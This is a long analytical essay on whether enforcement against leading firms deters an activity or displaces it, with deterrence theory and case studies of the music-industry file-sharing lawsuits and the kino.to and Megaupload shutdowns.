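# What enforcement against a few leading firms deterred in file-sharing, encryption, online gambling and cryptocurrency, and what it implies for frontier AI

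## How enforcement can reduce an activity or move it

An enforcement action is a lawsuit, prosecution, seizure, sanction or regulatory order against a named firm or person. Over the past three decades, governments and industries have brought such actions against the best-known suppliers of encryption, file-sharing, online gambling and cryptocurrency services, usually hoping to curb the whole activity as well as the one supplier. When a court closes a website that streams films without a licence, its users may give up pirated films or switch to another site the next day. The defendant loses either way, so finding out which happened requires looking beyond the court record to what everyone else did afterwards. The same uncertainty now surrounds legal action against frontier AI firms, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability.

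### Deterrence, displacement and new suppliers

Specific deterrence occurs when the target of an enforcement action stops or changes its conduct. General deterrence occurs when others stop or change theirs because they fear the same action. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of research on punishment and crime, adds incapacitation, meaning the crimes that an offender cannot commit while in prison. Seizing a website's servers works in much the same way, because the operator temporarily cannot run the site, even if undeterred. Nagin doubts that prison produces specific deterrence, since compared with milder penalties it seems either to leave later offending unchanged or to raise it slightly.

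Displacement means that the activity continues with another supplier, in another place or by another method. The idea comes from research on policing. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police forces from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactics or type of offence. Researchers call displacement "benign" when the new crime does less harm than the original and "malign" when it does more.

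The Center uses "displacement" only for offenders who adapt, and "replacement" for newcomers who fill a gap. The distinction matters because enforcement can create the opening for new suppliers. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied Mexican towns after close mayoral elections. Drug-related violence rose substantially where the party that favoured crackdowns had narrowly won, and the evidence suggested that rival traffickers were trying to take territory from gangs that the crackdowns had weakened.

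Displacement does not always happen. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports a 2008 review of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects, which checked for displacement or its opposite 572 times. Displacement appeared in 26% of these checks. The opposite, a fall in crime in places or at times that the project had not covered, appeared in 27%. Offenders know only some places and methods, and new ones take effort to learn. A casual shoplifter will not cross town because the local supermarket has hired a guard. Committed offenders and those who make a living from crime are more likely to move.

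These findings come mostly from streets and shops, and I would not carry them over to websites unchanged.

A person who wants a pirated film can find another site with one search, which takes less effort than walking to an unfamiliar district. The 26% figure therefore probably understates how common displacement is online.

### The chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in the eighteenth century that what curbs crime is "not the cruelty of punishments, but their infallibility". The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper he first published in 1968, turned the argument into a calculation. A person commits an offence if its expected value exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. With a gain Y, a probability of conviction p and a punishment worth f in money, the expected utility of the offence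 is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. To see which matters more, compare a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine with a 20% chance of a $500 fine. Both cost $100 on average. Someone indifferent to risk treats them alike, someone who dislikes risk fears the rare large fine more, and someone who enjoys risk minds the frequent small one more. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought probability the stronger deterrent. In his model that holds only if offenders, on balance, like risk.

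The case that certainty of punishment deters more than severity therefore rests on evidence rather than logic. Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail led many people to pay overdue court fines. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more, cut arrests by about 20% among people one conviction away from that sentence, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and two studies of young people who had just become liable to adult punishment found no convincing drop in offending. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters little, possibly nothing, and that most deterrence comes from the chance of being caught. People can lose friends, standing and a job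 because of an arrest, whatever the court does later.

*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of the economics literature, likewise found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Mears and Stafford, 2025) argues that it remains unclear under what conditions punishment deters, because every punishment has some certainty, severity and speed, and most researchers have studied only one of these at a time. This objection weakens any general ranking of the three, but Mears and Stafford also say that harsher penalties may achieve little while the chance of punishment is low.

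Enforcement against a few leading firms may deter firms from becoming large and visible more than it deters them from the activity. If an authority brought one case a year, always against the largest of 200 unlicensed streaming sites, the largest site would run a serious risk. The site in 150th place would run almost none, and doubling the penalty would barely affect its decision.

### Whether firms learn from one another's punishment

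The evidence on deterring companies is mixed. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed 265 studies of legal measures against corporate offending. Punitive sanctions tended to deter, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and it was the weaker study designs that showed an effect. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 58 studies and found that regulatory policy, such as inspections, was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred them consistently.

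Some individual studies have found strong general deterrence. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. One additional fine for water pollution cut the rate of violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and mills that weren't fined responded almost as strongly as the one that was. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection did much less than an extra fine, even though detection usually matters most, because the mills already had to report their own emissions every month and regulators punished few of the violations they knew about. Each fine raised the mills' estimate of the chance that a known violation would be punished.

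Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began to issue press releases about serious violators, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff to estimate the effect on other workplaces, and calculated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy reports 73% fewer violations among similar facilities within five kilometres.

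Paper mills and factories, however, are unusually responsive to enforcement against others. Each is an accountable supplier, with a known owner, assets and staff within reach of a court, and records that an investigator can inspect. General deterrence of this strength is much less likely among suppliers who, unlike a mill, can change their name overnight and reopen on a server abroad.

### When moving an activity makes it worse

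An enforcement action can succeed even if it displaces some offences. If a closure prevents 100 offences and causes 50 elsewhere, the total still falls by 50. The comparison is harder when an offence at the new supplier does more damage than one at the old supplier.

Let t be the harm per unit of activity at the target, r the harm per unit at the suppliers that replace it, and d the diversion rate, the share of the target's former activity that continues elsewhere after the closure. If the target handled Q units, the harm was Q × t before the closure and is d × Q × r after it. The ratio of the second amount to the first is d × (r/t), so the closure reduces the harm from that activity only if this ratio is below 1.

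In a hypothetical case, six users in ten move elsewhere, so d = 0.6. If the replacements are one and a half times as harmful, harm falls by 10%, to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 of its original level. If they are twice as harmful (r/t = 2), harm rises by 20%, to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its original level, even though four users in ten have stopped altogether. At that ratio, enforcement reduces harm only if fewer than half the users move.

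One case came close to the break-even point, though it followed a product change rather than an enforcement action. In 2010 the maker of the painkiller OxyContin reformulated it to make abuse harder, and many users turned to heroin. According to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the change prevented, so d × (r/t), measured in deaths, was about 1.

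Replacement suppliers are likely to be more harmful where the target was accountable and they are not. A large platform can remove material, answer a court order and keep records, while an anonymous successor may do none of these. In such cases, r is also the hardest quantity in the formula to measure. Licensed alternatives, meaning lawful services that meet much the same demand, lower d because users who move to them no longer take part in the unlawful activity. Chalfin and McCrary found that ordinary crime similarly responds to the availability of attractive legal work.

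The formula assumes that the target closes. If it stays open and reforms, the sum must also include the harm from its remaining activity. The formula also leaves out people who never used the target. General deterrence may lead some of them to stop using similar services, and news coverage may draw others in, as it did after the German streaming site kino.to was shut down in 2011.

### How to measure the change

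A fall in activity after an enforcement action does not prove that the action caused it. People watch fewer films in summer, and a new lawful service may have opened in the same month. Difference-in-differences addresses this problem by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a court in country A closes a streaming site, and visits to unlicensed sites there drop from 100 to 80 per thousand people. Over the same months, they drop from 100 to 90 in country B, where no court acted. About 10 of the 20-visit drop in A would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the closure is a drop of 10. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used this design to study kino.to, with France, Italy and the United Kingdom as the comparison countries.

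The method depends on two assumptions: A and B were on the same path before the closure, and the closure did not affect B. Displacement violates the second assumption. If the ten visits that A lost through the closure had gone to B, visits in B would have stayed at 100 instead of dropping to 90. The method would then report a fall of 20, although the closure had not reduced the total for the two countries. General deterrence also violates the second assumption, but it makes the method understate the effect. Anyone who had compared the fined paper mill with the unpunished ones would have concluded that fines do almost nothing, because mills across the state had improved.

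Even a good comparison can mislead if enforcement makes people report their behaviour less honestly. Suppose 30% of people use an unlicensed service and admit it in a survey. If a third of them start to lie after well-publicised lawsuits, the survey will show a fall to 20% even though no one has stopped. Shimshack and Ward faced this problem because they studied mills that reported their own pollution, and mill operators who fear a fine have more reason to understate it. They checked whether mills in states with recent fines looked less compliant when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. Surveys of file-sharers rarely allow such a test.

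Studies that cover only a short period after enforcement also tend to overstate its lasting effect. Users need time to find a substitute and new suppliers need time to open, so the drop is likely to be largest in the first weeks after a closure. Aguiar and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that music sales rose by about 25% after anti-piracy laws in France and Sweden, but that the gain diminished after six months.

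Many of the figures in public debate come from parties with a stake in what they show. A trade association that wants more lawsuits, an agency defending its budget and a company seeking a lighter penalty each choose what to count and over which period. Their figures may be right, but they deserve less weight when outsiders cannot see the underlying data.

Some activity that seems to stop after enforcement continues unseen. A gambler who starts using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer elsewhere, often in another country, drops out of the national count but goes on gambling. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly warns that published rates of displacement for street crime may be too low, because offenders may move to jurisdictions that share no data or to offences that few victims report. Records from users' own devices can catch some of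 this movement, but counts by internet providers or by the closed service itself will miss most of it.

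## The music industry's lawsuits against file-sharing companies and their users

Napster, which the American student Shawn Fanning released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Each song travelled directly between two users, an arrangement known as peer-to-peer (P2P), but Napster's own servers kept the list of who was online and what they offered. Record labels sued in December 1999, arguing that running the list made Napster responsible for the copying. In March 2001 a court ordered Napster to keep copyrighted music off its network, and the company shut the whole network down that July to comply (Bachmann 2007, *Lesson Spurned?*).

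The injunction stopped Napster, but it came too late to stop file-sharing. Press coverage of the case had introduced file-sharing to a huge audience, and several other networks were already running. Napster had carried only music, but many of the newer networks also carried films, pictures and software, so users who switched could infringe copyright on more kinds of work.

### Kazaa, Grokster and LimeWire

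Kazaa, the most popular successor, had no central list of songs. Some of its users' computers did the indexing, so a search still worked even if the company's machines were switched off. Grokster ran on the same network. LimeWire used Gnutella, a set of published rules that no company owned and any programmer could build on.

| Service | Company behind it | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | Napster Inc., California | US injunction in March 2001; closed that July |
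| Kazaa | At first a company based in the Netherlands, with a Swedish and a Danish founder; from 2002 Sharman Networks, registered in Vanuatu and run from Sydney | Lost in an Australian court in 2005; paid over $100 million and agreed to filter in 2006 |
| Grokster | Grokster Ltd, registered on the Caribbean island of Nevis | Lost in the US Supreme Court in June 2005; closed that November |
| Morpheus | StreamCast Networks, United States | Grokster's co-defendant; lost again in a lower court in 2006 |
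| LimeWire | Lime Wire LLC, New York, controlled by Mark Gorton | US injunction in October 2010; settled for $105 million in 2011 |

Registering a company on a distant island delayed court action but did not prevent it. Sharman's managers lived in Australia, where a court could reach them, and a Los Angeles judge ruled in 2003 that the labels could also sue the company in California because it did business with people there. All these firms earned money from advertising or software sales, so they had bank accounts, business partners and something to lose. They were accountable suppliers by the standard of the previous section, though Sharman and Grokster were harder to pursue in court than Napster.

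The law protected these companies for longer than their location did. Grokster and StreamCast argued that they could not control what people did with their software, and two lower courts ruled in their favour. In June 2005 the Supreme Court decided that a firm that distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for its users' infringement, even if it keeps no central list of files. Grokster and StreamCast had sought to attract former Napster users, which helped to prove that aim.

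After the ruling, the industry's trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), sent warning letters to several other file-sharing firms. WinMX went offline within three months, and the New York company behind eDonkey later stopped distributing its program and paid a settlement. These firms had received direct threats, so their retreat is weak evidence of how the ruling affected firms that had not. The eDonkey network kept running because volunteers maintained a second program, eMule, that connected to it.

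The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *RIAA v. The People* (2008) describes a similar pattern across the whole decade. Napster's users went to Aimster and AudioGalaxy, then to LimeWire, Morpheus and Kazaa, and then partly to eDonkey and BitTorrent. iMesh, BearShare and Kazaa agreed to filter out infringing files and promptly lost users to programs that did not filter. BitTorrent was largely the work of one unemployed developer. The foundation, an American digital-rights group that had helped to defend StreamCast, had an interest in concluding that suing companies fails. But the order in which users moved between programs is not in dispute, and each step moved them towards software that depended less on any one company.

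The injunction against LimeWire is the industry's best evidence that its lawsuits reduced file-sharing. The market-research firm NPD Group estimated that 9% of American internet users were downloading music from P2P networks at the end of 2010, after the injunction, compared with 16% three years earlier. But three years is a long period, and streaming services were spreading during it. Some LimeWire users moved to FrostWire, which other programmers had built from LimeWire's published code.

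### Suing the users

While the lower courts were still siding with Grokster, the RIAA began suing people who used file-sharing software. Its investigators searched Kazaa for users offering large numbers of songs and noted their internet addresses, but they needed the internet providers to match those addresses to names. At first the RIAA used a special kind of subpoena that required neither a lawsuit nor a judge's approval. It announced its first 261 suits on 8 September 2003. In December an appeals court ruled that this subpoena did not cover P2P users. From January 2004 the labels instead sued unnamed "John Doe" defendants and asked a judge to order the provider to identify them.

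According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the industry had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people by late 2007. Most paid between $3,000 and $11,000. The first jury to hear one of the cases awarded $222,000 against Jammie Thomas over 24 songs, but the judge later ordered a new trial.

The odds of getting caught were still tiny. Thirty thousand cases in five years is 6,000 a year, or one for every 3,000 of the 18 million Americans who downloaded music, by the lowest survey estimate from the period. With a settlement of $4,000, the expected cost to the average downloader was about $1.30 a year. The RIAA looked for people who shared 1,000 songs or more, so heavy sharers ran a higher risk and people who only downloaded ran almost none. On Becker's model, in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against the expected punishment, a cost that small should have changed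 behavior very little.

### What 2,000 Kazaa users did

Bhattacharjee and three co-authors studied how users responded by observing them instead of asking them. According to Copyright Evidence's *Bhattacharjee, Gopal, Lertwachara and Marsden (2006b)*, a database entry on their paper, they picked 2,056 Kazaa users from the 6,000 most active and balanced the sample by genre of music. A program recorded what each user shared from March 2003 to March 2004, without contacting them. The period included four events: the RIAA's announcement on 26 June that it would sue individuals, the first suits in September, the appeals court ruling in December and the first John Doe suits in January.

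Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012) quotes the results at length. After the June announcement, people went online less often, although they shared more files. Over all four events, most heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90%, and most lighter sharers cut theirs, typically to about a third. After the December ruling, which made users harder to identify, those still on the network began to use it more often. That reversal is good evidence that legal risk mattered, since a general loss of interest in Kazaa would not have reversed when lawsuits became harder.

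Yet the researchers also found that plenty of music remained available. This is because a downloader needs only one copy. If 1,000 people offer a song and 900 stop, 100 copies remain, and each download can become a new source. To make a popular song hard to find, the industry would have had to deter nearly everyone sharing it, in many countries at once, because a downloader in Ohio could copy from a sharer in Poland.

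The study sampled the most active users, who had the most to fear, so its findings may not hold for occasional users. The researchers also could not rule out that some people who shared less on Kazaa were sharing more elsewhere.

### Surveys taken in the middle of a lawsuit campaign

Pew Research Center's telephone survey *Sharp decline in music file swappers* (January 2004) reported that 29% of American internet users downloaded music in spring 2003 and 14% in November and December, after the first suits. Pew's follow-up, *14% of Internet users say they no longer download music files*, put the figure at 18% in February 2004. About 6 million people said they had stopped because of the suits. Taken literally, that is about 3,000 people deterred for each of the 1,977 the RIAA had sued by then.

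The survey may well have overstated the drop in downloading, because a stranger was phoning people to ask about something for which the industry was demanding thousands of dollars from others. Mary Madden, who co-wrote the first survey, conceded in Pew Research Center's *The RIAA lawsuits against online music file sharers* that "some people may simply be less likely to admit to downloading now". She also said that she had never seen an internet activity drop so sharply, and that records from people's computers showed a decline too.

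Those records do show a fall, though its size varies. The research firm comScore, which monitored a panel of computers, found 15% fewer people running Kazaa in November 2003 than a year earlier, far less than the fall Pew found. That year-on-year comparison probably hides growth in early 2003. Nielsen//NetRatings, which measured from late June to late September, found a fall of 41%. Monitoring avoids the problem of people lying in telephone surveys, but the firms counted only the programs they had chosen to track, most of which were older, popular ones.

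NPD also monitored volunteers' computers. Joyce (2003), in *RIAA's Subpoena Strategy is Chilling Downloads*, reported NPD's finding that 14.5 million American households acquired music files in April 2003, 12.7 million in May and 10.4 million in June. The RIAA announced its lawsuits against individuals only on 26 June, so they are unlikely to explain most of this decline. Publicity about earlier legal action may have contributed. In April the RIAA had sued four students who ran campus search engines, and a court had ordered the internet provider Verizon to hand over subscribers' names. NPD's Russ Crupnick thought the drop was too steep to be seasonal, but would not call the legal campaign its sole cause.

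The people who stopped in those months were lighter users than those who stayed. The number of households fell by 28% and the number of files by 23%, so the average among those who remained rose from 59 files a month to 63. The Kazaa study found the steepest cuts among heavy sharers, but it counted files that people offered, while NPD counted files that people acquired. Both results can be true, because a heavy user who feared a lawsuit could stop offering files and keep downloading.

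### The rebound

In 2007, Bachmann reanalyzed the survey data with a third wave from January 2005. The share of internet users who downloaded music had fallen from 29% before the lawsuits to 14.5% in late 2003, then risen to 22% in 2005. The proportion sharing files of any kind was 21% before the lawsuits, slightly lower in late 2003 and 24% in 2005. Bachmann concluded that the lawsuits had scared people off downloading music for a while but barely affected file-sharing, and that their effect was wearing off.

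The second part of that conclusion depends on the starting point. A separate survey in June 2003 had found 28% of internet users sharing files, and by that measure sharing fell by eight points before the end of the year. The questions also did not distinguish lawful files from unlawful ones. The lawsuits seem to have deterred inexperienced users more than experienced ones, a difference the average does not show. Among people who had been online for at least seven years, file-sharing rose from 20% to 27% during 2003, while among the newest users it fell from 17% to 12%.

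Much of the rebound in music downloading also seems to have come from paid services, and none of it from P2P networks. Madden and Rainie (2005), in *Music and video downloading moves beyond P2P*, asked downloaders where they got their files. The share of music downloaders using P2P networks fell from 31% in February 2004 to 21% in January 2005, which works out at a fall from about 5.6% to about 4.6% of all internet users. Over the same year, the share using paid services doubled from 17% to 34%. The one-point fall among internet users is within the margin of error, the later question also covered video, and Madden and Rainie warned that people might have become shy of admitting to P2P use. Still, the survey is poor evidence that users had gone back to Kazaa.

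Some people had switched to sharing files privately. In 2005, 19% of people who downloaded music or video had copied files from someone else's iPod or other player, and 28% had received them by email or instant message. The RIAA's investigators could not see these exchanges because they found their targets by searching public networks. Among people who had given up downloading, 28% named the lawsuits or fear of trouble as their main reason, and 15% named viruses, pop-up advertisements and other computer problems.

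Measurements of internet traffic are a third source of evidence. *Is P2P dying or just hiding?*, by Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues, compared an hour of traffic recorded in May 2003 with an hour recorded in January 2004 on the same trunk line between San Jose and Seattle. Many programs had begun to disguise themselves by using unusual network ports, so the researchers identified P2P traffic by the strings of data that each program sends at the start of a transfer. P2P traffic rose from 26 to 33.4 megabits per second southbound and fell from 70.3 to 63.2 northbound, so the total barely changed, from 96.3 to 96.6.

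Although the total stayed flat, Kazaa's network had shrunk and BitTorrent's traffic had more than doubled. The researchers suggested that people may have moved to escape the lawsuits, most of which targeted users of Kazaa's network. This is the clearest sign of displacement in the file-sharing evidence, but it rests on two hours of traffic on one cable, and the second hour was later in the day, when more people were at home. Traffic volume is also a poor measure of how many people were downloading. One film takes up as much data as a couple of hundred songs, so a rise in film downloads could have hidden a fall in the number of music downloaders.

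### Whether the lawsuits arrested growth

The RIAA did not claim to have ended file-sharing. Gain's *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation* (2008) reports that the RIAA cited NPD figures showing that households downloading music from P2P networks had risen only from 6.9 million in April 2003 to 7.8 million in March 2007, while broadband connections had more than doubled. It also cited a survey in which 73% of people knew that free downloading was illegal, up from 37% on a similar question in 2003. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Court Action Does Not Reduce File-Sharing* (2006), the international industry body IFPI likewise said it was "containing" a problem that had stayed level for two years despite 20,000 cases in 17 countries.

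The argument is reasonable, but its numbers are shaky. NPD had earlier put the April 2003 figure at 14.5 million households, more than twice the RIAA's baseline, presumably because the two counts used different definitions. Comparing P2P use with broadband also assumes that people who got broadband in 2006 were as keen on free music as those who got it in 2002, though the early adopters were probably keener. None of these figures comes from a difference-in-differences comparison with a country where the industry sued nobody.

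The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the campaign a failure. It cited data from the monitoring firm BigChampagne showing that P2P traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. It also cited a 2004 survey in which 88% of children aged 8 to 18 believed P2P downloading was illegal and 56% continued to do it. The doubling may overstate the growth, because September 2003 was close to the bottom of that year's slump. BigChampagne's later figures look more like a plateau: 8.9 million people online at once in June 2005, 10 million in May 2006 and an average of 9.35 million in 2007. Growth had slowed, as the industry said, but the lawsuits were only one possible reason.

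Paid download stores also expanded within eight weeks of the first suits. Apple opened iTunes to Windows users in mid-October 2003, and Napster returned as a paid store later that month. These stores cannot explain why Pew's figure halved, because Pew's question counted paid downloads too, but they could explain why P2P use stayed low afterwards. Their sales were still small in March 2005, when NPD counted 26 million songs sold by digital stores and 243 million downloaded from P2P services, according to Internet News' *P2Ps Still Dominate Downloads* (2005).

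Two studies of how the lawsuits affected album sales reached opposite conclusions. According to Copyright Evidence's *Blackburn (2004)*, David Blackburn estimated that the campaign raised sales by about 2.9% in the 23 weeks after the industry announced it, too short a period to show a lasting effect. In *Did the RIAA's Prosecution of Music Piracy Impact Music Sales?*, Mitchell, Scott and Brown (2018) used monthly sales from 1994 to 2014 and found that albums sold worse when there were more news stories about RIAA lawsuits, which they interpreted as customer backlash. They found that the number of suits filed had no effect.

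Neither study separates the effect of the lawsuits from that of the paid stores. The stores let people buy one song instead of a whole album, and they grew while the RIAA was suing, so album sales would have fallen even if nobody had resented the lawsuits. Mitchell and his co-authors left single-song sales out of their data. The RIAA announced in late 2008 that it would stop suing people in large numbers.

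## The shutdowns of Megaupload and kino.to

By the time the American music industry stopped suing file-sharers in large numbers, file hosts and linking sites offered an easier way to get free films than file-sharing software. A file host, or cyberlocker, stores users' files on its own servers and gives each file a web address. Megaupload was the largest. A linking site, such as kino.to, holds almost no films itself. It catalogues the addresses of films on file hosts so that viewers can search for a title and watch it in a browser. Both kinds of site made money from advertising, and file hosts also sold subscriptions for faster downloads. In a 2011 survey of Germans who used unlicensed sources for films and television, 80% relied mainly on file hosts and linking sites and only 2% on BitTorrent.

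Police closed kino.to in June 2011 and Megaupload in January 2012, and both closures took users and operators by surprise. That makes them unusually useful to economists, as the nearest substitute for an experiment on how piracy affects buying. Ideally, researchers would stop a random half of a large group from pirating, but Danaher, Smith and Telang knew of nobody who had done this when they wrote *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms* (2014). Simply comparing people who pirate with people who don't is misleading, because keen film fans tend to pirate more and buy more.

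### The raid on kino.to

German police raided kino.to on 8 June 2011 and arrested 13 suspects. Courts later sent six members of its management to prison, for up to four and a half years. A court in Leipzig found that the site had 1.3 million links to some 21,000 films and 106,000 television episodes. Users had clicked on those links 1.74 billion times in the nine months before the raid, and advertising had brought in about €150,000 a month. After the raid, visitors to the address saw a police notice warning that people who had made or distributed unlawful copies might face prosecution.

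To find out what the site's users did next, Aguiar and colleagues obtained browsing records from the market-research firm Nielsen. The records listed every web address that 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom visited on a computer during 2011. The researchers identified 20 unlicensed streaming sites in the German market and counted each person's weekly visits to them. They built similar lists for the other three countries, where almost nobody used kino.to, and compared how visits changed. Visits in Germany and the other countries had followed similar trends before June, and the researchers found no effect when they tested a false raid date halfway through the preceding months.

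Before the raid, kino.to received 79% of all visits to the 20 German sites, more than eight times as many as its nearest rival, movie2k.to. About 17% of the Germans in the sample had used kino.to that year. After the raid, these users' visits to all unlicensed sites fell by 27%. If none of them had switched to other sites, the fall would have been at least 79%. So of every 79 visits that kino.to lost, about 52 moved to other sites, a diversion rate of roughly two-thirds. The estimate is rough because the 27% is an average across light and heavy users, but it is one of the few diversion rates that can be calculated from observed behaviour. The drop was steepest in the first five weeks. Visits then partly recovered but stayed below their old level for the rest of the year.

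Aguiar and colleagues also report a fall of 4.5% for Germans as a whole. This figure gives every person equal weight, and five in six had never used kino.to, so it is about a sixth of the 27% fall among those who had. It does not measure the change in total visits, which dropped sharply in June and had almost returned to their earlier level by December.

The 43% of kino.to users who had already visited other unlicensed sites increased their visits to those sites more than other kino.to users did. Germans who had used only other unlicensed sites did not significantly change their habits. If the arrests and police notice had frightened viewers in general, these people should have cut back, so the data show no general deterrence among users.

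Few users turned to lawful services either. The researchers tracked visits to cinema websites, paid online video services and Amazon's DVD pages, and found no significant change among former kino.to users as a group. The one exception was users who had known no other unlicensed site, who visited cinema websites 2.6% more. Lawful online options in Germany were limited in 2011. Netflix did not arrive until 2014, and discs still made up more than 96% of the home video market. Even in late 2014, Apple's iTunes store offered 11,600 films in Germany, compared with the roughly 20,000 that kino.to had listed.

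### News of the raid and the market it left behind

Among Germans who had never used kino.to, visits to unlicensed sites rose by 0.8% on average. Almost all of the rise came from people who had clicked on a news article about the raid, whose visits rose by about 35%. Nearly half of the articles that people in the sample read mentioned alternative sites, and one headline announced that a successor was already online. About 11% warned that viewers might face prosecution, while 7% quoted lawyers or others who thought that watching a stream might be legal. The articles that named alternatives or suggested that watching might be legal accounted for the increase. Visits fell among readers of the warnings, but the fall was not statistically significant.

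The 35% figure, the study's best-known result, is based on 100 people and describes a small absolute change. Most of these people had visited few such sites or none, so the researchers added one to each person's weekly count before calculating percentages. For someone who started from zero, a 35% rise therefore means about one extra visit every three weeks. People already looking for free films were also more likely to come across an article that listed places to find them, so some of the effect may be piracy leading to news-reading. The finding does show that publicity can work against an enforcement action, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

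The market also changed shape.

| | kino.to | movie2k.to | kinoX.to | Other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the raid | about 80% | about 10% | not yet open | about 10% |
| Four weeks after | closed | about 55% | not yet open | about 45% |
| Eight weeks after | closed | about a third | about a third | about a third |

The new site, kinoX.to, opened about four weeks after the raid and immediately took 20% of the market. It brought visits back to the market as a whole, which fits the recovery in week five, rather than taking them from movie2k.to, whose traffic held steady. Opening a replacement was easy because fewer than 1% of kino.to's links led to file hosts that its owners controlled. The films stayed online, and a new operator only had to rebuild the catalogue. Similarly, after the authorities closed two other popular sites, kat.cr and zone-telechargement.com, in late 2016, several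 new ones appeared within weeks.

A second raid like the first would have used about as many police resources but removed about a third of the German market instead of four-fifths. Aguiar and colleagues make this point, but caution that they observed only six months and that one site might have become dominant again later.

### How Megaupload's rivals reacted

On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department shut down Megaupload and its streaming site, Megavideo. Investigators carried out raids in eight countries, and police in New Zealand arrested the founder, Kim Dotcom, at his home. Megaupload was not an American company, but it leased servers in the United States, which allowed American prosecutors to act against it. It held 25 petabytes of files and at its peak accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic. According to the indictment, 90% of its 66.6 million registered users had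 never stored anything there, so most of them presumably came to download other people's files.

Within days of Megaupload's shutdown, two rivals, FileSonic and Fileserve, restricted every download to the person who had uploaded the file, which made the services useless for sharing films. Others closed, cut back their functions or stopped paying people to upload popular files. Nobody had charged these companies, so their retreat is a clear case of general deterrence. The reaction was much stronger than in Germany seven months earlier, when movie2k.to carried on after the shutdown of kino.to.

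The difference probably comes from what each business needed. A file host rents servers and bandwidth on a large scale, collects subscriptions through payment companies and has equipment that police can seize. That makes it look more like an accountable supplier than a linking site, which needs little beyond a database and a domain name. A host could also stop the unlawful use and keep the customers who stored their own files, whereas a linking site that gave up unlicensed films would have had no business left.

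Other suppliers filled some of the gap. Aguiar and colleagues cite Tobias Lauinger and others, who found that new file hosts entered the market at a faster rate after the closure. *The Decline of Online Piracy* (Quintais and Poort, 2019) reports that the same researchers concluded that action against file hosts inconvenienced users but had a limited effect on what they could find. The researchers thought that file hosts were most vulnerable to measures that cut off their outside revenue.

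### Digital film sales in 12 countries

Brett Danaher, an economist quoted in TorrentFreak's *Megaupload Shutdown Boosted Movie Revenues* (2013), said he had wanted to test the argument that closing sites like Megaupload is a game of whack-a-mole. Megaupload disappeared everywhere on the same day, which made it hard to find a comparison group. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) therefore compared countries where many people had used it with countries where few had. If some users turned to lawful purchases, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular.

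They divided the number of visitors to Megaupload and Megavideo in December 2011 by the number of internet users in each of 12 countries. The result ranged from 1.8% in the United States to 16.9% in Spain, with France at 11.1%. Three major Hollywood studios then supplied weekly figures for digital sales and rentals from September 2011 to May 2012. The model was

ln(sales) = country effect + week effect + country's own trend + β × M × After

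where M is the share of internet users who had visited Megaupload and After is 1 from the week of the closure and 0 before it. The coefficient β measures how much more sales rose in countries with more users. Across the versions of the model that Danaher and Smith trusted most, each additional percentage point of M went with about 2.5% to 3.3% more sales, and 2.5% to 3.1% more rentals, over the 18 weeks that followed.

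Applied to all 12 countries, these estimates imply that the closure raised digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. The three studios gained between 53,500 and 66,400 extra purchases and rentals a week, worth about $400,000 to $500,000. Megaupload and Megavideo had drawn around 24 million visitors from the same countries in December, so the gain was roughly one transaction a month for every hundred former visitors.

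Danaher and Smith had to account for the Christmas season, when sales jump everywhere but had jumped less in the countries that used Megaupload most. They still found the effect after dropping those weeks. They also ran the analysis on the following winter, when no such site had been shut down, and found no similar rise after January. Seasonal sales patterns are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

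The direction of the gain is more certain than its size. Much of the pattern in sales comes from four countries (France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico), and an unrelated boost to digital films there in early 2012 would have produced the same pattern. At the low end of the estimates, the closure raised sales by about 52% in Spain, where people had been buying only 2,400 of the studios' films a week, and by about 5% in the United States, where they had been buying 166,000. Americans accounted for well over half of all purchases and rentals, so most of the extra revenue in the headline figure comes from applying the estimated relationship between Megaupload use and sales to the country that had used Megaupload least. The studios' data are also private, although Danaher and Smith state that the studios had no control over the findings.

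The researchers saw no sign of the gain fading, but could follow it for only 18 weeks. Because rivals withdrew at the same time, the estimate combines the effect of the closure with its deterrent effect on them. Closing another large host would probably produce a smaller gain if its competitors carried on as before.

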